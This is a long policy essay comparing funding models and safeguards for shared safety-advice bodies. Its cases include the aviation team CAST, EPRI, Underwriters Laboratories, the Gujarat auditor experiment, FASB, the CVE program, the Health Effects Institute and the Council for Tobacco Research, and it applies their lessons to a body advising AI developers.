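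Suppose the altitude callouts scored 3 for effectiveness and 2.5 for feasibility (these scores are invented). Multiplying them gives 7.5, which is above the cut-off of 5.1, so the callouts would be a high priority. A second idea that scored 4 and 1.2 would get 4.8 and fall below the cut-off, even though the analysts rated it more effective at preventing accidents.

This is more open than private bargaining, since anyone can see why the second idea lost, but it still gives members considerable influence. People from the organisations that would have to carry out the measures help to score feasibility, and the second team adjusted those scores until everyone agreed. The team also set the cut-off after sorting the ideas by score. An expensive measure, or one that needs a new regulation, can drop out without anyone having to argue that it wouldn't work.

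The team had sorted the 192 ideas into 20 projects, and 13 contained at least one idea above the cut-off. Earlier work had already dealt with six of these. Of the other seven, one needed more research and other projects covered another, so CAST approved five. Each came with deadlines and named organisations responsible for meeting them. For pilot training, the airlines' trade association had to produce a guide by June 2001. The FAA would then send out a bulletin "strongly recommending" the topics. The recommendation was voluntary, but the FAA would check which airlines did not teach the topics, and check again in August 2002.

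CAST later added another calculation to compare projects aimed at different kinds of accident. The calculation weights each past accident by severity and estimates how much of the risk a project would remove. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) expresses severity in full planeloads, so an accident that kills half the people on board counts as 0.5. By this measure, 65 accidents over those years added up to 13.9 planeloads. A project that would have had a 60% chance of preventing a crash with no survivors would get credit for 0.6 of a planeload, assuming it had been in place on every plane.

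### Review by outsiders

DIERS researchers presented their work to other engineers at a 1985 symposium. AIChE's list of the symposium papers includes a critique of some industrial uses of the new bench apparatus. DIERS also runs "round-robin" tests, in which several laboratories make the same measurement and each compares its result with the others' combined results. This way, a company can learn that its measurements are inaccurate without having to take a competitor's word for it. The Frontier Model Forum could use similar tests to check whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak the same way.

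CAST's first team compared its conclusions with earlier studies by the Flight Safety Foundation and other organisations, and found similar causes and remedies. This was a sensible but fairly weak check on the new method, because people in the same profession studying similar accidents could make the same mistakes.

GAO's review was tougher, partly because the auditors had no stake in the programme. They judged the two-team process reasonable but found that CAST's project-tracking system lacked basic information about commitments and deadlines. Of the five teams across the wider programme that had measures under way, only one had an adequate way to tell whether its measures worked. The committee agreed to improve its tracking, but the FAA and its parent department thought GAO wanted too much detail, since a steering committee could not review every organisation's internal plans.

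### Publication, revision and the law

DIERS finished its research in 1984 and released the results to the public in 1985 and 1986, so any advantage the sponsors got from paying was short-lived. The consortium then became a users' group, and more than 200 companies eventually asked to join, though only 29 had paid for the original research. By the reasoning about free riding, those 29 should have waited for somebody else to pay, but the research cost them roughly $55,000 each, and perhaps they didn't think waiting was worthwhile.

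CCPS grew from 39 member companies to more than 180 in its first thirty years, according to AIChE (2015), and it has published more than 100 books. Meanwhile, in 1990, Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to issue regulations and guidance on preventing chemical accidents, according to Chemical Processing's *Grasp All the Lessons of Bhopal*.

Regulators can hardly specify the right way to build and run every kind of plant. The American workplace safety regulator's 1992 rule on hazardous chemical processes instead requires employers to document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". The rule does not define these practices, so companies and inspectors look to published documents. A non-mandatory appendix to the rule lists CCPS's book on hazard evaluation as a source of further information.

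After an accident, lawyers for the injured can also cite a published guideline as evidence of what a careful company would have done, and a company that followed the guideline can cite it in its defense. The guideline isn't law, and a court may give it little weight. But members who know that their advice could be used in a lawsuit have another reason to word it loosely.

Keeping guidance up to date is often slower than writing it, since the original urgency has gone. DIERS members meet twice a year and do much of the work as volunteers. Around 2023, Doup listed seven technical projects, of which three were forming a team and one of those three had no leader. CAST tried to avoid such delays by keeping a permanent group of analysts after each project team disbanded. The group followed up existing projects and began to look for risks in reports of minor incidents, so that CAST could change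 its advice without waiting for a crash.

### How much of the 83% belongs to the aviation team

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* claims that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits the fall to CAST's measures, while the FAA more carefully attributes it to CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

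Flying was already getting safer before CAST existed. Werfelman (2024) reports a study finding that, over five decades, a passenger's risk of dying on a scheduled flight fell by about half every ten years. If American aviation had followed that trend, a risk of 100 in 1998 would have fallen to about 50 in 2008. An 83% fall would have brought it down to 17. On this rough comparison, 50 points of the fall match the trend, and the other 33 would be due to CAST and anything else unusual about the decade. However, the trend was worldwide and did not continue by itself, and some of CAST's work may have helped sustain it.

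The choice of starting years also affects how large the improvement looks. GAO counted 1,756 deaths in American commercial aviation from 1988 to 1997. The 841 deaths in the bad spell before CAST's founding equal nearly half that total, in a quarter of the time. A comparison that starts from those years would probably show a large improvement even if nobody had done anything, because such a bad run was unlikely to continue.

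CAST's own analysts put the risk reduction lower, at 73% by the end of the government's 2007 financial year, according to Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part in CAST's work (AeroSafety World, 2007). The analysts estimated how much of the risk in past accidents the measures would remove, so the figure depends on their judgement of how well each measure works. They also estimated that the plan would cost $540m over 13 years and save more than $670m a year. The plan would have covered its cost even if it had saved only a tenth of that.

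CAST's top-priority measure, terrain warning systems, shows why the credit is hard to divide. These systems compare a plane's position with a map of the ground and alert the pilots before they hit it. By 2009, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2009), no plane with a working system had ever had this kind of accident. The equipment seems to have been a great success, but CAST did not invent or first propose it. *TAWS* (2006) recounts that after a crash near Cali, Colombia, killed 159 people in 1995, accident investigators had urged the FAA to examine the equipment and to require it if it worked.

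When CAST's team wrote its plan in August 1999, the regulation was already in its final stages, Boeing and Airbus were fitting terrain-warning equipment to new planes, and the big airlines were voluntarily adding it to old ones. The Controlled Flight Into Terrain Joint Safety Implementation Team's *Implementation Plan for Terrain Avoidance Warning System (TAWS)* (1999) put the total cost at $328.3m and set out who would handle certification, installation and training. The plan may well have made the change quicker and smoother, but most of those planes would probably have got the equipment anyway, so CAST should not get credit for all the lives the equipment saved.

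GAO warned in 2000 that fatal accidents were too rare to show whether any particular measure worked, and recommended counting the events that tend to come before them. One team working on engine failures already planned to do this. It had recommended more thorough inspections, and would count the cracks they found in engine disks, the heavy spinning parts that can break up and tear through a plane. Inspectors were likely to find a crack only about once in 25,000 inspections, so even this count would take two to five years to show whether the inspections worked.

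## Who pays, and what each funding model does to the advice

It can take years to show that guidance on rare accidents works, as it did with CAST's engine inspections, so a shared body needs funders who will pay before anyone can tell whether its guidance works. They might be members, customers, insurers, taxpayers or donors. These groups want different things, and what they want tends to affect the advice.

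### Splitting a $50m bill among five members

Suppose five developers set up a body that costs $50m a year. Their combined revenue is $100bn, of which the largest earns 60% and the others earn 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%. They could pay equal dues, pay in proportion to revenue, or pay in proportion to revenue with a cap, so that no developer supplies more than a quarter of the budget.

| Share of revenue | Equal dues | Dues by revenue | Dues by revenue, capped at 25% of the budget |
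|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $10m | $30m | $12.5m |
| 25% | $10m | $12.5m | $12.5m |
| 10% | $10m | $5m | $12.5m |
| 4% | $10m | $2m | $10m |
| 1% | $10m | $0.5m | $2.5m |

Equal dues are simple, and no member can demand a bigger say on the grounds that it pays more. But if five members split a $50m budget equally, each owes $10m, which is 1% of the smallest developer's revenue and less than 0.02% of the largest's. The smallest would probably leave, and the other four would then owe $12.5m each. To keep everyone, the members could lower the dues to what the smallest will accept. If that is $1m, the body has $5m a year, enough to write up what its members already know but probably not enough to run many experiments.

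Dues based on revenue solve that problem but make the body depend on the largest developer, which now pays $30m. Its exit would remove 60% of the budget. Suppose the staff draft advice to run the break-in test for twice as long, which would delay that developer's next release by a month. Because they know it pays most of their salaries, they may soften the wording before it complains or threatens to leave.

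A cap of $12.5m per member reduces this dependence but raises the smaller members' bills. The two largest developers pay $12.5m each, which leaves $25m. Splitting that by revenue would charge the developer with a 10% share $16.7m, so it also pays the capped $12.5m. The last two split the remaining $12.5m four to one, which raises the smallest member's bill from $0.5m to $2.5m and the second-smallest's from $2m to $10m. Both now pay 0.25% of their revenue, 12 times the largest developer's rate, and either might decide that the advice isn't worth it.

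The cap also causes problems when a member leaves. If the largest developer goes, the body loses only $12.5m. But under a 25% cap, the four remaining members can raise $50m only if each pays a quarter, which would raise the smallest member's bill to $12.5m. The body would have to cut its budget or suspend the cap.

A reserve fund gives an advice body time to decide what to do when a major funder leaves. Suppose the body charges developers in proportion to their revenue and has saved $30m when the largest one leaves, cutting its income to $20m a year. It could spend $40m in the first year and $30m in the second, which would use up the reserve, and $20m a year after that. It would still end up much smaller, but it could finish studies and find new members first. Saving $5m a year, the body would need six years to build that reserve, so a young body has little protection.

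A reserve also weakens members' threats to leave, because the body can publish an unwelcome report and still pay its staff. But too large a reserve would let it ignore reasonable complaints as well. Long commitments, such as the Frontier Model Forum's three years, also weaken these threats. If all the members sign in the same year, though, they can all leave together, so it is safer to stagger the dates.

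### Voluntary dues with a tax in the background

American electricity companies set up the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) partly to avoid a tax. According to EPRI Journal (2022), Congress proposed a federal research agency in 1971, and the companies created a private alternative the following April. The Senate plan would have taxed electricity to fund government-managed research (EPRI, 1981). This gave companies a reason not to free ride, because if too few had paid voluntarily, they might all have had to pay for a programme they did not control.

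The scale of the industry's joint projects was another reason, besides the tax. The industry already ran these projects through committees that met a few times a year. According to the National Academies, the projects' expected cost had reached several billion dollars over ten years, and the companies recognised that they needed full-time managers and experts. EPRI's original dues followed a fixed formula based on each company's number of customers, power generation and revenue.

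By 1981 EPRI had 650 sponsors, with about 70% of the country's generating capacity. Its budget for 1982 was $270m, or roughly $415,000 per sponsor. The owners of the remaining 30% could still benefit, since EPRI gave technical information to members of the public who asked. The sponsors could tolerate this because most were local monopolies that could generally recover approved costs from their customers, and a free rider in the next state could not take those customers away.

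EPRI's funders had a good deal of influence. About 450 industry representatives sat on committees that reviewed its programmes and priorities. Its founders recognised that these committees might not understand what the public needed, so they added an advisory council of 25 people, including seven state utility regulators. The council could comment on the research but did not control it.

EPRI began with long-term research, but by 1981 it had shifted heavily towards its members' more immediate problems. It attributed the change to national priorities, which is plausible after two oil shocks and the accident at Three Mile Island. But companies that have to justify their dues also tend to prefer results they can use soon.

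GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* reports that the companies cut research spending by about a third between 1993 and 1996, to $476m, as they prepared for competition. EPRI accounted for only part of that spending, but GAO's *Federal Research* found that many companies were moving away from collaborative, long-term work in particular. Electricity and gas companies together cut basic research by two thirds between 1995 and 1996, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Research Support for the Power Industry*. A company with competitors could no longer count on its customers to cover the dues, and a rival that didn't pay dues would have lower costs.

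AI developers are closer to the electricity companies of the 1990s than to those of the 1970s. They already compete for customers, and no regulator guarantees that they will recover what they spend. This may help explain why the Frontier Model Forum raises so little.

EPRI survived, and its members can now choose much of what they pay for. EPRI separates its research into an annual portfolio, supplemental projects and a technology innovation programme, and funds each differently. A 2025 EPRI price list for East Kentucky Power Cooperative includes programmes on boilers and power-plant piping. The cooperative was in the last year of a three-year commitment and had to spend at least $250,000 on non-nuclear research.

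Letting members choose which subjects to fund keeps those who would reject one large bill, but it leaves unpopular subjects without money. For example, AI developers might all pay for advice on jailbreaks, which embarrass them in public, but not for a study of whether the standard break-in test misses something.

### From insurers' money to manufacturers' fees

In 1893 the Chicago World's Fair had miles of electrical wiring behind walls of plaster and jute, and fire insurers considered refusing to cover it. They brought in William Merrill, an electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring. The next year, with backing from insurers and some equipment makers, he opened a testing laboratory that later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). UL's *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, records that he and his small team carried out 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000, or $40 per test.

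Fire insurers were good funders in one important respect, because they lost money when buildings burned down. They therefore wanted to know whether a lamp socket was safe, whereas its manufacturer might have wanted to hear that it was. The insurers also gave Merrill access to hundreds of companies and many insured buildings, so he could learn from fires that no single manufacturer would have known about.

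But insurers worry about claims, and some harm never leads to one. UL and other fire-prevention experts helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. Asbestos resists fire very well, but breathing in its fibres can kill people. Few people understood that danger at the time, so a laboratory with different funders might have made the same mistake, but fire insurers have little reason to pay for research on lungs.

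Insurers also cap their payouts, which weakens their incentive to fund advice on preventing catastrophes. If a policy covers an AI developer for up to $50m, the insurer saves the same amount by preventing a $50m accident as by preventing a $5bn one. It will pay for advice on common, moderately expensive accidents and may neglect the rare, enormous ones that competing developers already neglect.

The insurers' trade association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, became UL's sponsor and in 1903 put up money for a fireproof headquarters, according to *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc*. Later, an official of the National Board worried about being drawn into lawsuits over UL's decisions, and Merrill objected to publicity that exaggerated the insurers' contributions because he wanted manufacturers to see UL as independent. The two organisations separated their finances in 1917, and UL then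 relied on the fees manufacturers paid for product testing.

Manufacturers' fees could easily have led UL to approve everything, but it had several defences. Manufacturers paid whether a product passed or failed, and about half failed. UL did not work as a consultant on products that had failed, so it never had to judge its own advice. Its inspectors visited factories to check that the goods on sale matched the laboratory sample. Committees that included many insurance experts reviewed its findings, and a manager from a fire insurance company chaired its board from 1921 to 1938.

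Insurers stopped paying Underwriters Laboratories (UL) but kept reading its test results. If UL had approved dangerous products, insurers would have stopped trusting its label, and manufacturers would have had less reason to buy it. This account comes from UL's own history, which is unlikely to say much about tests that went wrong. An advisory body that charges for help has a weaker safeguard, because outsiders may never see the advice. Its income also depends on what customers order, and a developer won't order a study of a problem it doesn't suspect.

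### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

Fees for service worked badly in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. From 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), but honest measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors could not have been doing all the work.

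Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old system and changed four things for the other 233:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random, so a factory could not shop around for a lenient one.
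- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year. That covered the average cost of doing the job properly.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

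Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the independent engineers found that 59% did. The auditors placed 73% of factories just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), while the engineers put 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

The new system made such false readings about 80% less likely, but auditors still placed 39% of factories just under the particle limit, while the engineers placed 14% there. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories where they had the new terms. The improvement therefore came from the terms and did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

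The factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers think those readings were genuine. Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Penalties probably explain this. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

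Because all four changes were introduced together, nobody can say how much the common pool did by itself. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They argue that the changes depended on one another. For example, a higher fee without checks would have let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. They tentatively estimate a cost of $1,300 and a benefit of $7,300 per factory, and acknowledge that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

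UL's customers paid it too, so payment by the inspected company does not always ruin the result. One difference is that insurers relied on UL's label, whereas Gujarat's regulator thought the audits were useless and reviewed them mostly as a formality. But payment can still distort the result when the people using it care about it. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake, even though investors cared a great deal about the ratings.

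### From auditing to advice

An advisory body could copy much of the Gujarat arrangement. Members could pay into a pool in advance, with no refund for advice they disliked. The body could assign specialists to developers and pay them enough to do the work properly. It could also have a second team check some of the advice.

But checking would be harder than it was in Gujarat, where the engineers could go back to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant. For the break-in test, a second team could give the model more time and better tools, and see whether it got into a network that the first team had declared out of reach. That would reveal one kind of bad advice, but no measurement can settle whether the resulting risk is acceptable, or whether the body should have studied a different danger.

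Gujarat's auditors wrote down false numbers, whereas a shared body worried about its largest member's reaction would more likely leave out a recommendation or weaken it with "where appropriate". An accuracy bonus would not prevent either. The experiment is good evidence that payment affects what people report, but only indirect evidence about what they choose to recommend.

The shortage of qualified testers is another obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, enough to assign them at random and replace them if necessary, but few organisations other than the developers can test a frontier model well. Developers can also decline honest advice, whereas Gujarat's dirtiest factories faced closure if they ignored the results.

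### A fee that companies can't refuse

The Gujarat researchers raised the money for the common pool themselves. A permanent pool would need a regular income, which a levy required by law can provide without letting any payer withdraw.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for American companies, used to rely partly on voluntary contributions, including from accounting firms and companies with a direct interest in its rules. A donor that disliked a proposed rule could give less the following year. Section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced those contributions with a compulsory annual fee on companies that sell securities to the public.

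Each company pays according to its market value. CFO Dive (2026) reports that 8,706 companies paid a total of $42.9m in 2024, an average of about $4,900. Very few would find their bill worth disputing, and none can free ride by refusing to pay.

A levy on AI developers would fall more heavily on each payer. FASB's fees for 2026 came to about $29m, just over half its budget of $55.3m. If five developers split $29m equally, each would pay nearly $6m. They could not opt out, but they would have good reason to lobby whoever set the fee.

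The person or agency that oversees the fee becomes very important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, reviews the fee for the Financial Accounting Standards Board every year. It also controls the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors and receives a fee under the same section of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to the SEC, the oversight board's fee cannot exceed its "recoverable budget expenses", so it can't charge more to protect itself against a bad year.

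In January 2026 the SEC cut the budget of the PCAOB, the audit oversight board, by 9.4%, to $362.1m, and its fee by 18.4%, to $306m (Ho 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The SEC's chairman called this a first step in "refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission" (Atkins 2026, *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*). Some observers told CFO Dive that they saw the cuts as an attempt to weaken enforcement. The SEC was able to reduce the board's funding without any auditor withholding payment.

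A guaranteed income protects a body from angry payers, but it doesn't determine what the body works on. FASB's own fee fell by 11% in 2026 while its budget barely changed, which Jack Castonguay, who teaches accounting at Hofstra University, saw as ordinary cost-cutting. Francine McKenna, another accounting academic, expected the board to move quickly on favoured subjects such as cryptocurrency and leave others waiting for years.

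A levy also removes a useful warning of poor advice, because companies that must pay can only complain, whereas members of a voluntary body can stop paying. A compulsory levy is easier to justify for FASB, whose rules listed companies have to follow, than for a body whose advice companies may decline. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokers, also charges fees to the firms it regulates.

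### One government contract

Governments can pay for guidance and give it to everyone, including companies too small or too careless to join a club. The CVE Program does something like this for software security. It gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that suppliers, customers and emergency teams know they are discussing the same one. MITRE, a non-profit, runs the program under contract to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the American government.

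In April 2025, MITRE warned that its funding for CVE, which had been the common reference list of security flaws for 25 years, would end the next day (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). MITRE told KrebsOnSecurity that the existing list would stay online but that it would add no new flaws after 16 April (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). A MITRE vice-president warned of damage to national databases, security products, emergency response and critical infrastructure.

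CISA extended the contract that night. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that the $57.8m contract already included an option to continue until March 2026, so the government could act quickly once it decided to. CISA, the programme's only major funder, called it "invaluable" and a priority, yet the programme had come within hours of stopping.

CISA was facing deep budget and staff cuts at the time, for reasons unrelated to the catalogue's quality. The catalogue's users had no contract to enforce and no dues to increase. A body that gets 60% of its money from one member is safer, because it can at least ask its other members for funding.

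The near-miss also encouraged rivals. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reported that other organisations were preparing replacements. Some members of CVE's own board launched a non-profit, the CVE Foundation, to keep the programme stable and independent, according to Tenable's *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year* (2025). A backup is reassuring, but competing catalogues could give the same flaw different numbers, which is the confusion CVE exists to prevent.

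In January 2026, officials told CVE's board that there would be "no funding cliff in March" and that plans ran well beyond that date, according to minutes quoted by the security news outlet CSO (2026). CISA's acting director called the programme "fully funded". This is better than an 11-month extension, but the catalogue still depends on CISA.

The American and British AI institutes each get most of their funding from one government. This frees them from relying on developers' dues but makes them vulnerable to changes in political priorities. A new government might want them to work more on military rivals and less on accidents, or might want to cut their budget.

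### Donors and mixed funding

Philanthropy can pay for work that neither companies nor governments want. A foundation doesn't need to sell a model or win an election, so it can support a risky study even if the result might embarrass companies and governments. METR's comparisons of developers' safety policies depend mainly on philanthropic funding.

Donors have preferences too, and may favour a dramatic danger over a dull one, or a new study over years of updating old guidance. Some may own shares in the companies under study. A donor can also lose interest even when the work is as good as before. After two rounds of grants, the AI Safety Fund had less than $2.8m of its original $12m left for further grants and running costs, unless someone had added money.

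A body can reduce its dependence on any one payer by combining sources. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the American government and the motor industry. Suppose the $50m body in the earlier example raised $20m from members in proportion to revenue, $20m from a government and $10m from donors. The largest developer would pay $12m, or 24% of the budget, slightly less than under the 25% cap. The smallest would pay $0.2m. But the government would now supply 40%, so the body would have to worry about the government withdrawing.

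Several funding sources can also shrink at the same time. In the mid-1990s, GAO found that some American states' electricity research programmes were losing contributions from utilities while money from the federal energy department and state budgets was also falling. Repayments from oil companies that had overcharged customers, which had helped fund the research, were shrinking too.

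## Keeping the advice neutral

Drawing on several kinds of funder makes a shared body less likely to lose its income overnight, but somebody still has to decide what the advice says. Suppose the $50m body with five member developers is drafting guidance on the break-in test. Its advice could be biased in three ways:

- It could favour its funders over the public. All five developers want to release models sooner, so the body recommends a short test that misses some dangerous ones.
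- It could favour large members over small ones. The guidance calls for a full-time team of 40 testers, which the largest developer already has and the smallest cannot afford.
- It could favour one technical approach over another. Most of the staff used to build simulated networks, so they recommend those and neglect trials that compare people with and without the model.

A safeguard against one bias may do nothing about the others. For example, directors from outside the industry could reject the short test but might not notice that the staff favour one method.

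### Matching the safeguard to the bias

To keep funders from controlling the advice, a body can give most board seats to people who don't work for the funders. How these directors are appointed also matters. If the members choose them and decide every year whether to keep them, a director who wants to stay has a reason to please the members. The body could instead have, for example, nine directors who each serve a single six-year term, with three leaving every two years. No director would then be hoping for reappointment, and members who wanted a friendlier majority would need at least two rounds of appointments to get one. An outside organisation, such as a scientific academy, could also choose some of the directors.

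Limits on financial ties stop directors and staff from profiting when a member does well. In AI this mainly means shares, since a former employee's stake in a developer may be worth far more than a salary from the advisory body. The body can ask people who hold shares to sell them, or it can exclude those people from decisions about that developer.

A firewall separates funding the work from doing it. Members can suggest subjects and correct factual errors in a draft, but the body's own experts choose the studies and write the conclusions. The funding agreement should include the right to publish unwelcome results before anyone knows what the results are. It should also set a deadline for members' comments, such as 30 days, after which the body can publish. Without a deadline, a member can block a report by repeatedly asking for changes.

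Staff may also soften advice to a developer they hope to work for. A cooling-off period, during which they may not take a job with a member they have advised, makes this less tempting. A similar period can keep new recruits from judging a former employer's work.

Large members need different restraints. If votes were in proportion to dues, the developer that pays 60% of the $50m budget would win every vote by itself. Under the 25% cap, three developers would each have 25% of the votes, and the other two would have 20% and 5%. The smallest would have power out of proportion to its 5%. If two of the three biggest payers were in favour and everyone else was against, the vote would be tied at 50% each, and the smallest could decide it by changing sides. The developer with 20% would hold the deciding vote no more often than the smallest. Giving each member one vote would be simpler.

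A small developer's vote does little good if its rivals' engineers have already written the draft. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel*, an American court case about an engineering society, an employee of one company had helped write an official answer that hurt a smaller competitor. The advice body could pay small members for the time of the engineers they lend, publish what the advice would cost a developer of each size, and offer a cheaper method that catches the same problems. These measures would also help it answer the charge that large AI companies are forming a cartel.

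Technical favouritism is harder to deal with because the people responsible may have no stake in any company and may sincerely believe their method is best. Outside review helps only if some of the reviewers use a different method. CAST's comparison of its findings with earlier aviation studies was a weak check for this reason.

Publishing dissents lets specialists who lose a technical argument explain their reasoning. A specialist who thinks the body relies too heavily on simulated networks could publish a signed statement alongside the guidance, including what evidence would change her mind. Readers could see that the experts disagreed, and later tests might show who was right. A developer might follow whichever opinion is more convenient, but it would do so knowing the argument against it.

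### An institute for two sides that distrusted each other

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) began because American vehicle makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not trust each other's science. A 1977 law required the companies to test how their vehicles' emissions affected health. HEI's *Building Trusted Science To Inform Often Controversial Decisions* describes the research of that period as "dueling, defensive science" that did not advance understanding. The EPA's head and the companies' chief executives agreed there must be a better way, and HEI opened in 1980.

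Vehicle makers pay about half of HEI's budget and the EPA pays most of the rest. According to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019), the agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 was $25m, or about $5m a year. If the companies matched it, HEI had about $10m a year, more than three times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025.

The Health Effects Institute's board members work for neither side. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, who had investigated President Nixon as the Watergate special prosecutor, so he was unlikely to be seen as under anyone's control. The sponsors still have some influence over who serves. In August 2020, the institute announced new directors whom its sponsors had approved. Because the two sides want different things, each can block a candidate who seems too close to the other. But they might also agree to block someone who would annoy them both.

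Two committees of outside scientists do most of the technical supervision at the Health Effects Institute (HEI). The research committee chooses and oversees projects. The review committee has no part in choosing them, so it has no reason to defend a project that turns out badly. It examines the finished work and writes a commentary, which HEI publishes with the researchers' report whether or not the results suit the sponsors. HEI's energy programme, a newer project on oil and gas, vets its committee members for bias and conflicts of interest.

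HEI also avoids recommending policies. In *We have to reduce the exposure of people to diesel exhaust*, an HEI representative gave this as the main reason the institute stays unbiased when half its money comes from industry. The restriction makes it easier for opponents to share an institute, but a safety-advice body could not copy it completely. HEI can report how harmful diesel exhaust is and leave the EPA to set the limit, whereas developers want to know what they should do about a model.

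All this care takes time. In 1986, GAO reported in *Air Quality Standards* that HEI had 49 projects under way, at an estimated cost of $15m, but had completed only four.

### Checking the air-pollution studies

HEI's best-known test came from two studies it had not funded. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed about 8,000 adults, and an American Cancer Society study followed roughly half a million. Both found that people in places with more fine particles in the air died at higher rates, after allowing for smoking and other risks. Death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted place than in the least polluted in the Harvard study, and 17% higher in the larger one.

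The EPA relied heavily on these studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. The limits would be expensive for industry, and critics wanted the raw data to check the results. The Harvard researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they refused to give critics the data. According to DieselNet, a technical information service on engine emissions, the EPA, Congress and industry all asked HEI for an independent reassessment.

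HEI brought in a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician in Ottawa, that had not worked on either study. In *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, Krewski, Burnett and colleagues divided the job into two parts. They began by auditing a sample of the original records against the data the researchers had analysed, and then recalculated the published results. These checks could reveal copying errors, missing people or faulty arithmetic.

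The audit found some mistakes. The Harvard analysis had stopped counting some participants too early, and correcting this added 14 deaths and 928 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for one year). But the errors made little difference, and the team reproduced almost all the original numbers, including the 26%.

Krewski and colleagues then tried other statistical models, because correct arithmetic doesn't show that the researchers chose the right analysis. They checked whether something else about the cities, such as residents' income or another pollutant, might explain the result. The link between particles and deaths remained, but it was stronger among people with less schooling. Sulphur dioxide was also linked to deaths, and allowing for it weakened the link with particles in the Cancer Society data. The reanalysis therefore supported the studies behind the EPA's limits,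 but it also gave industry a good reason to ask whether fine particles caused all the deaths attributed to them.

Both sides could use the report, published in July 2000, and neither could easily dismiss it. The EPA continued to rely on the two studies, and a federal appeals court upheld its limits in 2002. Industry's lawyers and scientists could still dispute whether the particles themselves caused the deaths, but it was now much harder to claim that the researchers had miscalculated. HEI later supported a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society participants that covered 18 years and 116 cities.

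Some critics still wanted the data, and in August 2013, 13 years after the reanalysis, a committee of the House of Representatives voted to subpoena the EPA for it. HEI had settled whether the original results were reproducible, but the political argument continued.

The reanalysis was believable because both sides asked for it before they knew what it would find, and the people who did it had nothing to gain from either answer. The original researchers also trusted HEI with confidential records that they would not give to industry. An AI advisory body could use the same procedure when a developer says its model failed the break-in test and outsiders doubt it. A separate team could check the logs, repeat the test, and see whether different tools or more time changed the result.

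### Scientific advisers who did not control the research

In 1954, shortly after experiments showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, American cigarette makers founded what became the Council for Tobacco Research. They promised in newspaper advertisements across the country to support research into smoking and health, with advice from scientists who had no stake in the cigarette business. The first scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, was a well-known geneticist who had run a national cancer organisation. Over four decades the companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the council, and much of the money paid for respectable university research.

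The research nevertheless helped the companies claim that the dangers of smoking were still in doubt. Much of it was about the general biology of disease, which could be worth studying without showing whether cigarettes cause cancer. The council's officials could point to this work as a sign that science had not reached an answer. Yet when Cummings and colleagues (1991) surveyed researchers with council grants, most believed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal, diseases.

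The tobacco companies could also bypass their own scientific advisers. *Lawyer Control of the Tobacco Industry's External Research Program* (Lisa Bero and colleagues, 1995) uses internal company documents to show that lawyers chose "special projects", often to help the companies in court or with legislators, and that these projects skipped the scientific board's normal review.

Control over publication was another weak point. Freddy Homburger, who had council money to study hamsters that breathed cigarette smoke, found cancer in their larynxes. He later said that the council had changed his grant into a contract that gave it more control over what he published, and had pressed him not to call the growths cancer. The council closed in 1998 as part of the industry's legal settlements. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades,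 partly through the council.

| Safeguard | Health Effects Institute | Council for Tobacco Research |
|---|---|---|
| Funders with different interests | A regulator and the companies it regulates | Missing: only tobacco companies paid |
| Independent control | Outside directors, subject to sponsors' approval | Missing: the companies were in charge |
| Scientists choose the projects | A committee of outside scientists | Bypassed: lawyers chose the special projects |
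| Separate review of results | A second committee, which publishes its commentary | Missing |
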